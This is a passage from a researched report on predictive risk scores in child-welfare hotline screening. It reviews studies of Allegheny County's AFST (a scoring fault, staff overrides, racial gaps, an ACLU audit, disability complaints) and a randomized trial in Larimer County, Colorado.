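To look for errors of omission, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals with similar shown scores. Among referrals with shown scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose assessed score was higher and only about 30 percent of the others. If staff had followed the display blindly, the two rates would have been the same. Staff were as likely to investigate a referral that should have had the flag as one that did, even when a child's shown removal score was more than 12 points too low.

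Staff therefore avoided many errors of omission, but perhaps not all. They closed 29 percent of the referrals that should have had a flag, though some of these closures may have been correct.

The evidence on errors of commission is much thinner. Staff investigated 66 percent of all referrals that displayed the mandatory flag, but only 57 percent of those that displayed it wrongly. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that people were more willing to override a false flag. If their sample had about as many false flags as the revised one, however, 57 percent is about 23 of 41 referrals. At 66 percent, it would have been 27, so the finding depends on about four decisions.

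The comparison also can't show whether a false flag misled anyone, because that requires comparing the wrongly flagged referrals with similar ones that had no flag. Fogliato and colleagues did this and found that staff were more likely to investigate the wrongly flagged referrals. The difference did not meet their strict standard for statistical significance, but if the flag had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. Investigations of wrongly flagged families also seemed less likely to lead to services. The researchers see a slight tendency toward automation bias, which is a reasonable reading of so few cases.

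### Why staff corrected high scores less clearly

When the shown score was too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found little difference from correctly scored referrals, except among the highest scores. The two later analyses agree that staff responded much more strongly to scores that were too low:

| Study | Comparison group | Shown score too low | Shown score too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Same range of shown scores (11 to 15) | Almost 60% investigated, compared with about 30% | Little difference |
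| Fogliato and colleagues | Same assessed score | 1.7 times the odds of investigation | 1.2 times the odds |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | Same shown score | 12 points more likely to be investigated | 4 points less likely |

The middle row, unlike the other two, compares families with the same shown score. Among these families, those with overestimated scores have lower assessed scores, so staff who judged the facts correctly should have investigated them less often. Cheng and Chouldechova found a small difference in this direction. Fogliato and colleagues compared families with the same assessed score and found that those with overestimated scores were slightly more likely to be investigated, as one would expect if the high shown score had some influence.

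That extra caution may have been justified. Among investigated families with similarly low assessed scores, those whose displayed scores were too high were no less likely to receive services than those whose scores were displayed correctly.

Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate a family needlessly than miss a child in danger, and that overestimates may be harder to spot. A screener who sees a low score and then reads about several earlier removals has a concrete reason to distrust the score. When the score is high and the file is thin, the screener may suspect that the records contain something he or she hasn't found.

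People do not always lean toward caution when a recommendation is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland sentencing errors by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which judges showed nearly the opposite pattern to Allegheny's screeners. For violent offenses, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

### Whether staff detected the errors

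De-Arteaga and colleagues write that workers were "seemingly able to identify" underestimated risk. The county's 2024 review treats the results as evidence that staff use the score without relying on it too much. The county's claim is easier to support, because staff could produce these results without noticing that any score was wrong.

Screeners heard the caller's account and could look up the correct records, including the history that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. A screener could therefore appear to correct wrong scores without ever looking at them. From the call and the records alone, she might investigate 30 percent of families with an assessed score of 13 and 60 percent of those with an assessed score of 18. If the fault displayed a 13 for both groups, a researcher would find that she investigated the underestimated families twice as often.

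The pattern of investigations changed when Allegheny County adopted the score, so staff did not ignore it entirely. But before they could see any score, they already investigated families with higher assessed scores more often. Fogliato and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.90 between the assessed score and the investigation rate in that earlier period, compared with 0.98 afterward. (These correlations use the average rate at each score, so they are little help in judging how predictable a single decision was.) Much of the apparent correction could therefore have come from staff continuing to judge cases as they had before.

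The size of the apparent correction supports this explanation. Staff investigated underestimated families more often than correctly scored families with the same assessed score. The odds were 1.7 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance of investigation to 63 percent. If staff had only worked out the right score, the two rates would have been the same, so they must have been responding to something that the assessed score did not capture.

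Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the fault did not affect cases at random. They trained two models to predict the size of the error from information about each case, and both did considerably better than guessing. This makes sense because a false zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is zero, while families with long histories had more information to lose. Those families may also have differed from others in ways that concerned screeners.

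Nobody noticed the fault for a long time, which is further evidence that screeners did not often recognize miscalculated scores. If they had, one of them would probably have reported the problem. They may have noticed scores that seemed too low, but the tool did not display its inputs, so they couldn't easily tell a calculation error from a correctly calculated score they disagreed with.

Staff who make sound decisions from independent information protect children from a wrong score, even if nobody detects the error. But this protection depends on what staff know about the family. The county most wanted the score to help when the caller gives few details and the screener has no time to search the records, but in those cases she has little basis for disagreeing with the score.

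### Outcomes and changes in the records

Investigation results are a partly independent check, because investigators never saw the score. Among investigated referrals with shown scores of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Fogliato and colleagues compared families with the same assessed score and found that the underestimated families had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having a closed case reopened.

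Overall, the share of investigations that led to services also rose after the county adopted the tool, from 18 to 21 percent in the 2020 paper, and the share connected to an existing case rose from 19 to 23 percent. These figures suggest that staff had good reasons for the investigations they chose. Because of selective labels, the figures can't show how many children staff missed.

A more serious problem, affecting both the decisions and the outcomes, is that some assessed scores may have been higher because the county investigated. Suppose a caller reports a neglectful mother, the tool displays a 12, and staff investigate. The investigator learns that the mother's partner, who has a criminal record, was responsible for the neglect, and updates the file. Researchers later recalculate the score as 17. In the data, staff appear to have corrected an underestimated score by investigating, but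 12 was the right score given what anyone knew at the time of the call.

If the county had closed the same referral, nobody would have learned about the partner, and the recalculated score would still be 12. This process would make underestimated referrals look more likely to be investigated even if staff had no special insight. It would also make them look more likely to lead to services, because the agency has more contact with families who have open cases and more chances to update their records.

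No one knows how often this happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues think changes in the records mattered less than the false zeros. That is plausible, but neither version of their study separates the two causes. Separating them is difficult because neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault. Researchers could try recalculating the scores using only information that the county held on the day of the call. Until then, the difference between 60 and 30 percent is better treated as an upper estimate of how well staff compensated for wrong scores.

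### Did experience without the tool help?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had helped. Many of the screeners had learned to make decisions from the raw records before the AFST existed, and newer staff might depend on the score more. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 screeners into three groups:

| Group | Definition | Screeners | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
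| Senior | At least 300 referrals before adoption and 300 after | 11 | 41% |
| Junior | Started after adoption and handled at least 300 | 16 | 34% |
| Temporary | Everyone else | 49 | 25% |

They used referrals from December 2016 to December 2019 to study how closely decisions followed the shown score. Their analysis of wrong scores stops in July 2018 because assessed scores were available only until then.

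Screeners' experience made no detectable difference to how they handled referrals with underestimated scores. For referrals without a mandatory flag, an underestimated score raised the chance of investigation by 14 percentage points among senior and temporary screeners and 15 among junior screeners. These figures come from comparing referrals with the same displayed score and similar allegations and families.

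When a senior screener had handled a flagged referral, supervisors were about 5 points less likely to approve an investigation if the score was too high than if it was correct. There was no such drop for the other groups. Senior screeners may have been better at explaining why a family did not need an investigation, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

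Junior screeners followed the shown score somewhat more closely than senior screeners. Each additional point raised the chance of investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. If these figures reflect the score's influence, a score that is 5 points too low would reduce the chance of investigation by about 4 percentage points with a senior screener and 5.5 with a junior one. Temporary staff followed the score about as closely as senior staff, so reliance on the score did not simply decrease with experience.

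Senior screeners were also more likely than junior screeners to recommend an investigation. At a shown score of 13, close to the average, the estimates imply a gap of about 6 percentage points for otherwise similar referrals. The way supervisors assign work could explain part of the gap. The two groups received referrals with similar scores, but supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff.

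Years of practice did not help screeners compensate for wrong scores, possibly because experience taught them little about which of their decisions were right. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners did not normally learn what happened to families after making a recommendation, except in rare cases such as a child's death.

### Staff who have never worked without a score

In the study of experience, junior screeners who had never done the job at this hotline without the AFST compensated for underestimates about as well as their senior colleagues. Families' protection from the fault therefore did not depend on knowledge that only people trained before 2016 had. This is mildly reassuring for an agency whose staff have all trained with a score.

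But these junior screeners had used the tool for at most two years when the data on wrong scores ended, and senior staff in their office still handled the largest share of referrals. The junior screeners could have learned from these colleagues to check the records. The result might not hold in an office where nobody remembers working without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova recommend that agencies with high turnover find ways to preserve this knowledge in their training. When the county introduced the AFST, its formal training was one three-hour session on how the model worked and how well it predicted.

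De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether the tool should display the information behind each score. A screener who saw "earlier referrals: 0" for a family she knew well might have discovered the fault within days. Or she might have trusted the summary, stopped opening the original records, and overlooked the history missing from it. The Allegheny data can't settle this, because the tool displayed only a score and sometimes a flag.

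A false low score could also have more influence now than in 2016 and 2017. Under Version 1 it could remove a flag, but since Version 2 it can also trigger the low-risk protocol and make closing the referral the default. No study has tested whether staff would still resist a false low score.

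## Racial gaps and screeners' reasons in Allegheny County

About half of Allegheny County's neglect referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its residents are Black. Before the county had a risk score, staff investigated a larger share of the referrals involving Black children. Two studies of this gap seem to conflict. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that staff using the AFST produced a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found that the AFST narrowed the gap that staff had produced without it.

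Both findings can be right because Cheng and colleagues compared staff's decisions with those of a hypothetical automated system, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff's decisions before and after the county adopted the tool.

### Staff compared with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues studied neglect referrals from August 2016 to May 2018, when the county used Version 1. They considered a hypothetical system that would investigate every referral scoring 15 or more and close the rest. They used recalculated scores, so the software fault does not affect that system's results.

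| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, cutoff of 15 | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| Staff with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Staff before the AFST (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |

Staff investigated 2,403 fewer Black children and 407 more white children than they would have by following the score alone. (A child reported twice counts twice.) For 22 percent of Black children, staff closed a referral that the automated system would have selected for investigation, and for 13 percent they investigated one that it would have closed. In Kentucky's bail courts, by contrast, overrides widened the racial gap.

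The county never had a rule like the one in this comparison, since supervisors could override even the "mandatory" flag. Cheng and colleagues chose a cutoff of 15 because the screen labeled scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because it gave an overall investigation rate close to the real one. It also gives the second-largest racial gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20, so another choice would probably have made the contrast smaller. Staff decisions had a smaller gap than the rule at every cutoff in that range.

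Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise "purely theoretical" because the county did not design the AFST to work without people. The comparison is still useful to any agency thinking of making its defaults harder to override.

Decisions with a smaller racial gap can still be less accurate. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as accurate if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a closure as accurate if neither happened. By this measure, staff were right for 46.5 percent of children, and the score alone would have been right for 51.0 percent. Staff did better than the score among children with the mandatory flag (37.5 percent compared with 32.1) but worse at every score below 10, where they investigated many children who were neither removed nor reported again. These figures are rough because closing a referral itself makes removal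 less likely and may make another report more likely.

Cheng and colleagues do not credit the AFST with narrowing the gap from 11 points to 9, since state law, county policy and the mix of referrals may also have affected it. The investigation rates they report also rise by about 10 points for both groups, whereas the first Stanford evaluation found a slight fall over nearly the same months. They counted every child whose referral was not marked as closed, so their count may have included undecided cases. Comparing staff with the score within one period is therefore safer than comparing results over time.

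### Staff before and after the AFST

Rittenhouse and colleagues had a longer series, with 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They classified a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child but no Black child. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group's investigation rate changed. If *B* is the rate for Black referrals and *W* the rate for white referrals, the estimated effect on the gap is

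(*B* after − *B* before) − (*W* after − *W* before).

A change that raised or lowered both rates equally cancels out. The AFST applied to both groups, so the result measures only the difference between its effects on them.

Before the AFST, staff investigated Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than white ones. After the tool was introduced, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. The investigation rate fell by about 4 points for Black referrals and hardly changed for white ones. Among referrals with the same risk score and similar allegations, callers and children, the initial gap was 6.4 points, and it fell by 3.1 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues had reported the same proportional reductions in an April 2024 working paper.

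The largest change was among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute this drop to the default of investigating these families. The software fault makes that explanation less certain, because staff investigated high-risk referrals at about the same rate during the fault whether or not the flag appeared. Rittenhouse and colleagues avoided the wrong scores by recalculating all of them with a later version of the model. This gives a consistent measure of risk, but it cannot show that staff were responding to a flag that was often missing.

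The other main doubt is whether something else that changed in 2016 narrowed the gap. The gap had no steady trend before then, and another cause would have had to affect mainly high-scoring referrals. The overall gap dropped sharply in the year of adoption and later rebounded, but the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted.

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, the two authors who built the AFST, still work with the county and disclose interests in a data analytics consulting company. The first Stanford evaluation, by researchers who did not build the tool, also found a narrower racial gap in investigations, which makes the direction of the result more believable.

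### How the score can narrow a gap smaller than its own

A risk score can have a larger racial gap than staff's decisions and still narrow the gap in those decisions. Suppose 40 percent of Black families and 25 percent of white families have high scores. Without the score, staff investigate 70 percent of high-scoring Black families, 60 percent of high-scoring white families and 40 percent of everyone else. If a default to investigate high-scoring families raises their rate to 80 percent for both races, the racial gap in overall investigation rates falls from 7 percentage points to 6.

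| Invented example, families investigated per 100 | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the score | 52 | 45 | 7 |
| Staff with the score | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| Score alone | 40 | 25 | 15 |

The default adds four Black families and five white ones, because staff had been screening out more of the high-scoring white families. If the county investigated only high-scoring families, the gap would more than double, because more Black families have high scores.

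Some of the real gap may be justified if Black children who reach the hotline are in more danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the gap among families whose children would be equally likely to enter foster care within six months if staff closed the referral. Because of selective labels, they could estimate this gap only as a range, which was 8.8 to 10.4 points before the AFST and 6.2 to 7.2 points afterward. This method treats a removal as evidence of maltreatment, although removal decisions can also be biased.

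The researchers also calculated a racial gap for each of 29 screeners who handled at least 20 calls in both periods. The gaps varied much less after adoption, and screeners with very large gaps moved closer to the average. This is some evidence of greater consistency, which the first Stanford evaluation had not found. But a screener with 20 calls can have a large gap by chance, so part of the earlier variation may have been noise.

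### The racial gap in removals

Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked whether any child on a referral was removed from home within three months. Among neglect referrals, removal was initially 3.7 percentage points more common for Black referrals, and this gap fell by 1.9 points.

Other county policies might also have reduced the gap. To account for them, the researchers compared neglect referrals with abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. They subtracted the change in the racial gap among abuse reports from the change among neglect referrals. The gap among abuse reports barely changed, which left a reduction of 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the initial gap. This comparison covers only 2015 to 2019 because the county had deleted older abuse reports.

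The estimate for removals is less certain than the one for investigations. Its margin of error, about 1.8 points, is just wide enough to include no effect, and the estimate is statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers usually apply.

A smaller gap could mean fewer removals of Black children, more removals of white children, or both. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the AFST led staff to investigate more high-risk white families in particular. They point to cases in which staff closed a referral but a child was removed within six months. These fell by 22 percent among white referrals and 11 percent among Black ones, which the researchers take as a sign that staff missed fewer serious cases.

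However, removals were falling in general. According to the study's figures, the share of abuse reports followed by a removal within six months fell by about 25 percent for white referrals and 20 percent for Black ones. The drop in missed cases was no larger, so it may have had little to do with the AFST.

There is better evidence that staff made fewer unnecessary investigations. The share of neglect referrals that staff investigated without confirming any allegation fell by 18 percent for both groups, while the equivalent share of abuse reports rose.

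### What screeners knew that the score did not

To learn why staff disagreed with the score, Cheng and colleagues visited the hotline office in July 2021, where they observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes the same team's research in more detail. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the AFST, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

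Screeners used details from the call to explain a score or discount it. When separated parents kept reporting each other, for example, a screener might decide that a high score reflected the custody dispute rather than danger to the child. In one case, staff overrode a high score because they attributed it to the record of the father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also investigated a low-scoring family because the caller had described worrying behavior by a visiting relative, on whom the model had no data.

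One screener said they would override the low-risk protocol after a caller reported that a mother was withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. The family had an earlier report of the same kind. This is only one case, but it suggests that screeners still considered the allegation when the default was to close the referral.

Seven of the 13 workers said they did not base decisions on race. Five screeners said they did consider it, to compensate for callers who report Black families too readily. One supervisor described the smaller racial gap as "not the intention, just the outcome." Nine workers thought the AFST scored families too high if they had extensive public records and too low if they had few. Black families are more likely to have extensive records, so discounting those records could narrow the gap unintentionally.

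This explanation is plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, and the county had changed the model in between. The researchers also showed workers the racial figures before asking about them, which may have prompted explanations that nobody had in mind at the time of the decisions.

### Guessing how the score worked

The county published detailed documents about the AFST but deliberately told screeners little about how it worked, so that they could not manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Most knew little about its inputs after years of use. They made guesses, which Kawakami and colleagues compared with the model's documentation:

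| What screeners believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raised the score | Repeated referrals did raise it |
| Contact with public services and courts raised it | Some records raised it and others lowered it; public benefits data no longer counted after November 2018 |
| More people on the referral raised it | More parents and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
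| Younger children raised it | Mostly true |
| The current allegation made little or no difference (some screeners) | Its broad category had counted since 2018 |

These beliefs affected decisions. A screener who attributed a high score to a large family, and thought family size was irrelevant to the child's safety, had a reason to disregard the score. The screener could be wrong about the cause, since extra children lowered the score.

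Workers bet informally on what a score would be, discussed surprising results with colleagues, and tested the model by running it again. A worker might calculate a score without one relative, then add the relative and compare. One screener who had said allegations did not matter saw a score rise after new allegations of drug use and neglect went into the record. A supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Such experiences made some workers distrust the tool.

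Withholding information did not entirely prevent manipulation. One worker, who believed that the allegation type affected the score, avoided entering too many allegations if they might raise the score unfairly.

### Pressure to agree with the score

Several workers felt management did not want them to disagree with the AFST too often. The county's analysts held monthly meetings about overrides of the high-risk protocol. Workers knew of no official limit on overrides, but some believed they had exceeded an unspoken one. A few said they sometimes went along with the score against their own judgment.

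Supervisors also disliked having to explain each override in writing. The developers meant this step to make people think, but supervisors found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When workers did get a response to their criticisms, it was often an explanation of why the score was right. Some stopped giving feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

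If they were right, adherence may have risen because disagreement came to seem pointless, and the county could easily mistake the rise for growing trust in the tool.

Workers also had reasons to resist the score. Investigators complained to one supervisor about unnecessary cases. The supervisor could not easily explain that high scores had led to them, because investigators do not see scores. The same supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators the work.

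Workers' accounts of their own decisions were not always reliable. One screener said the AFST had never changed their recommendation. But while a researcher watched, the same screener switched from closing a referral to investigating it after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it." The score was not high enough to trigger the protocol that makes investigation the default, but the screener treated it as if it were. Cheng and colleagues heard a similar mistake from a screener who thought staff had to investigate every high-risk referral.

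### A prediction that screeners did not want

Many screeners thought the AFST predicted the wrong thing. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, not whether a court would remove the child within two years, so they asked callers about food in the house, drug use and whether anyone had left the child alone.

Some screeners objected that removal is a poor measure of abuse. A teenager may enter foster care after refusing to go home following a family argument, while an abused child may stay at home with help. Another objection was that the agency's involvement makes removal more likely because, as one screener said, "we're the only ones that can remove the children."

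The county had chosen a longer period to make staff think beyond the immediate allegation. Some workers were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how to combine it with a judgment about present safety. Others rejected the idea altogether.

The score had the most influence when workers were unsure. All four supervisors and some screeners said it helped in borderline cases, and one screener relied on it more when in a hurry. Another found it useful for reports of dirty homes, where a screener's personal values might distort their view. Scores from about 10 to 14 helped little because workers did not know what to do with them.

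### The ACLU's audit

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined the score itself. The auditors used county records from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of a model in use in 2021. They argue that choices the developers treated as technical were policy decisions.

One such choice was to give each family the highest score of any child on the referral. A 15-year-old's score of 18 therefore puts the family in the high-risk protocol even if the call concerns a 5-year-old with a score of 5. Under this rule, 33 percent of Black households in the data would have been high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The auditors found much smaller racial differences in individual children's scores. The number of children did not explain the gap, because Black households had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

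The auditors also questioned inputs that record whether a person has ever had contact with a public system. These records never expire, and they are more common among Black households:

| Someone on the referral has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| In the juvenile probation system | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |

Dropping all of these permanent markers hardly affected the model's accuracy. It ranked children who were removed from home above others 73.9 percent of the time with the markers and 73.7 percent without them. The racial gap also changed little. Among referrals with at least five people, the difference in high-risk labels fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. Other inputs evidently carry much of the same information.

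The audit gives some support to the screeners who thought the AFST penalized families for long public records. It does not measure how staff responded to the scores, and the auditors say they are not trying to settle whether the tool is fair. They asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication.

### Disability complaints and the Justice Department

The model has also used records of mental health treatment. In the version the ACLU audited, a record that the alleged perpetrator had used public behavioral health services could raise a score by up to three points. This effect is clear because the auditors found people whose other inputs were identical. A parent who sees a private therapist would probably have no such record, and screeners had also noticed this difference.

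In the fall of 2022, several people filed civil rights complaints about the AFST, according to the Associated Press's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). One came from Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer whose client had an intellectual disability and was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Two unnamed sources told the Associated Press that lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to file complaints. A third said the same lawyers had discussed the tool's design with them in November. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids discrimination based on disability, which includes many mental health conditions.

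The department declined to comment, and the full extent of its interest was unknown. The county said it had not heard from the department and knew of no concerns about these inputs from earlier evaluations or community feedback. It defended the disability data as "predictive of the outcomes" and said parents with disabilities may need more support. It also said it had sometimes removed such data when updating the model.

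The county's defense concerns accuracy and does not address the complaints about discrimination. An input can predict removal because agencies have treated disabled parents more harshly in the past. The ACLU also found that, in Allegheny, a model without behavioral health data predicted almost as well as one with it. The version in use when the audit appeared nevertheless included diagnoses of mental and behavioral disorders.

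## The randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado

The Stanford evaluations of the AFST compared different years and relied on the agency's own records. A trial in Larimer County, Colorado, avoided both problems. From November 2020 to March 2022, workers could see a risk score for about half of the families reported to them, chosen at random, and researchers used hospital records to see how the children fared. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) found that children had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment when workers could see the score. Surprisingly, workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score.

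### A score without a recommendation

Most referrals in the county go to a team that meets the next weekday morning. Three or four teams meet each day, with about five members per team, including at least one supervisor. Someone reads the caller's account aloud, team members look up the family's child-welfare and criminal records, and one of them types notes into a shared document. The team talks until everyone agrees on whether to investigate. About 30 percent of referrals lead to an investigation.

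Rhema Vaithianathan's team also built this tool, which, like the AFST, scores children from 1 to 20 on their chance of removal from home within two years. The team used about 500,000 records of children named in Colorado referrals from 2010 to 2014. Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. It does not use the current allegation, race, ethnicity or disability. Other researchers ran a separate trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado.

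The screen listed every child's score and displayed the highest one most prominently. A chart also showed the chance of removal at each score, such as 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20, but teams seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

The county attached no recommendation to any score, so the trial could not measure how often workers followed or overrode one. In training, workers learned why they should not decide by the score alone. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may score 20, but workers should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

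### Random assignment by household

The first time a household appeared in the trial, the system randomly assigned it to have its score displayed or withheld. The household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The same pool of about 170 workers handled both groups and looked up every referral in the tool. If no score appeared, they wrote "No Score" and continued as usual.

Teams wrote down the score for 73 percent of the children for whom it was supposed to be available. They may have looked at other scores without recording them. For 11 percent of the children, they tried to view the score but the system failed to display it. The main results are intention-to-treat effects, which include all of these children whether or not the team saw the score.

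The random assignment also had faults. The organization running the tool accidentally overwrote some assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. A later correction moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. Siblings received separate assignments if the records listed no mother, but the tool showed scores for the whole family if any sibling was assigned to the group with scores. Three such siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of having no scores shown, instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjust for this. The final sample has 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals, and the two groups had similar histories before the trial.

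### Hospital records as a measure of harm

Hospital records are a more independent measure of harm than removals, case openings or new referrals. Grimon and Mills matched the children to statewide inpatient and emergency room records through June 2022. They left out the first 30 days after a referral, when an investigation might itself lead to a medical examination.

They combined six counts of hospital visits into a harm index. For each count *x*, they calculated

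*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the average among children without scores and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much children differ. The index is the average of the six *z* values, rescaled so that children in the group without scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A higher number means more harm. A single visit can count in several categories, and a visit in a rare category raises the index more than one in a common category.

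The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 4.6 percent of the time (*p* = 0.046). All six counts fell, though none of the individual changes meets the usual standard of *p* below 0.05:

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without score | Change with score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.11 |
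| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.59 |

Much of the improvement came from a small number of children. About 20 fewer children had harm scores in the top 1 percent, a drop of 60 percent. When the researchers considered only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

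The share of children with any hospital visit hardly changed, which suggests that families had not started avoiding hospitals. Grimon and Mills also found no improvement among children whose scores failed to appear. This would be expected if the score caused the benefit, but the group was too small to rule out an improvement as large as the main result.

The agency's own records do not confirm the benefit. The trial found no significant change in new referrals or removals, and it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. New referrals from the police, which Grimon and Mills consider more reliable than most, fell 12.5 percent and those from educators rose 7.6 percent, but either change could easily be due to chance.

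### What the researchers had planned

The American Economic Association runs a registry where researchers can record their plans before they see results. The trial's entry (AEA RCT Registry, 2020) originally listed dozens of outcomes, including new referrals, hospital treatment for injuries and school test scores. In September 2022, six months after the trial ended but before the hospital records arrived, the researchers added a detailed list of hospital outcomes. All six counts in the index correspond to items on that list, so the researchers are unlikely to have picked them because they gave a good result.

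Grimon and Mills had not decided in advance how to combine the counts, however, so they tried several other methods. Most gave *p* values close to 0.05, and counting each harmful visit only once gave 0.10. The direction of the result was the same with every method, but its statistical significance varied.

The sample for the hospital results has also changed. An earlier version, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025), reported 29 percent fewer injury admissions and a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower. Those figures covered only the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer. The researchers had not planned to restrict the sample this way. The 2026 figures of 21 percent and 0.05 cover the full sample, so they are the better ones to use.

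### The same number of investigations, but of different children

In Allegheny County, staff investigated more high-risk families after the county adopted the AFST. In Larimer County, the score changed neither the overall investigation rate nor the rate among high-scoring children. Children with high and low scores were about equally likely to be investigated, whether or not the team saw the score. An earlier draft found slightly fewer investigations of high-scoring children when the score was available, but Grimon and Mills traced this to 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow group that never used the tool.

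Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found a similar result in another large western county with team meetings, where access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families without increasing investigations of high-risk families, and the effect faded. By contrast, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that supervisors in Northampton County provided more services to the highest-risk children when they had a score.

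Investigations can become better targeted even if the rate stays the same at every score. Suppose 100 children have a score of 20, ten of them are in serious danger, and the team investigates 30 either way:

| Invented example | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 30 | 30 |
| In danger and investigated | 3 | 6 |
| In danger and not investigated | 7 | 4 |

Random assignment lets researchers look for this pattern because the two groups should contain the same number of children in danger. If the children whom teams decide not to investigate do better in one group, the teams in that group probably missed fewer children in danger. In the trial, the children whom teams decided not to investigate had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available (*p* of about 0.07).

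When teams had the score, investigators also found injuries more often in the homes they visited, in about 11 percent of cases compared with 6 percent without it. Among children with scores of 16 to 20, teams working without the score tended to investigate those who had suffered less hospital-recorded harm in the previous six months. That tendency disappeared when teams had the score, even though they could not see medical records.

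These results support better targeting as an explanation, but each household kept its assignment for later referrals. Children who were not investigated at first could therefore have benefited because a team saw the score again at the next referral and acted on it. The result was similar but less precise for children whom the county never investigated during the trial.

Better targeting can also explain the fall in harm only if investigations protect children very well. The uninvestigated children made up about 70 percent of the sample, so their improvement of 0.06 standard deviations accounts for 0.042 of the overall 0.05. If better targeting produced that improvement, the investigated 30 percent must have faced about 0.14 standard deviations more potential harm on average. Yet their actual harm did not rise, so investigations must have prevented roughly 0.17 standard deviations more harm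 per child than they did without the score. That is a third of the difference in harm between children in foster care and other children, which seems a lot for visits that rarely lead to removal. All of these estimates are imprecise, so the effect needed could be much smaller.

### The level of risk and the benefit of a visit

Grimon and Mills suggest that teams considered how much an investigation would help, as well as how much danger the child was in. Let *H*(0) be the harm a child can expect without an investigation and *H*(1) the harm with one. A risk score is an indication of *H*(0), but the benefit of investigating is

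*H*(0) − *H*(1).

Suppose one child has a 40 percent chance of injury, and another visit would reduce it only to 38 percent because an investigator has just been there. A second child has a 15 percent chance, which a visit would reduce to 5 percent. The first child has the higher risk, but visiting the second child would prevent five times as much harm.

Teams had reason to think this way, because the county had investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, and many already had open cases. But Grimon and Mills did not measure the benefit workers expected from each visit, so this account of the teams' reasoning is an interpretation of the results.

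They also suggest that the score changed what workers paid attention to. Workers already had access to almost all the information in the model, but someone had to search for it and put it together. Because the score summarized the family's past in a single number, the team could spend more time on the new allegation and on whether the child's situation had changed.

### Evidence from the meeting notes

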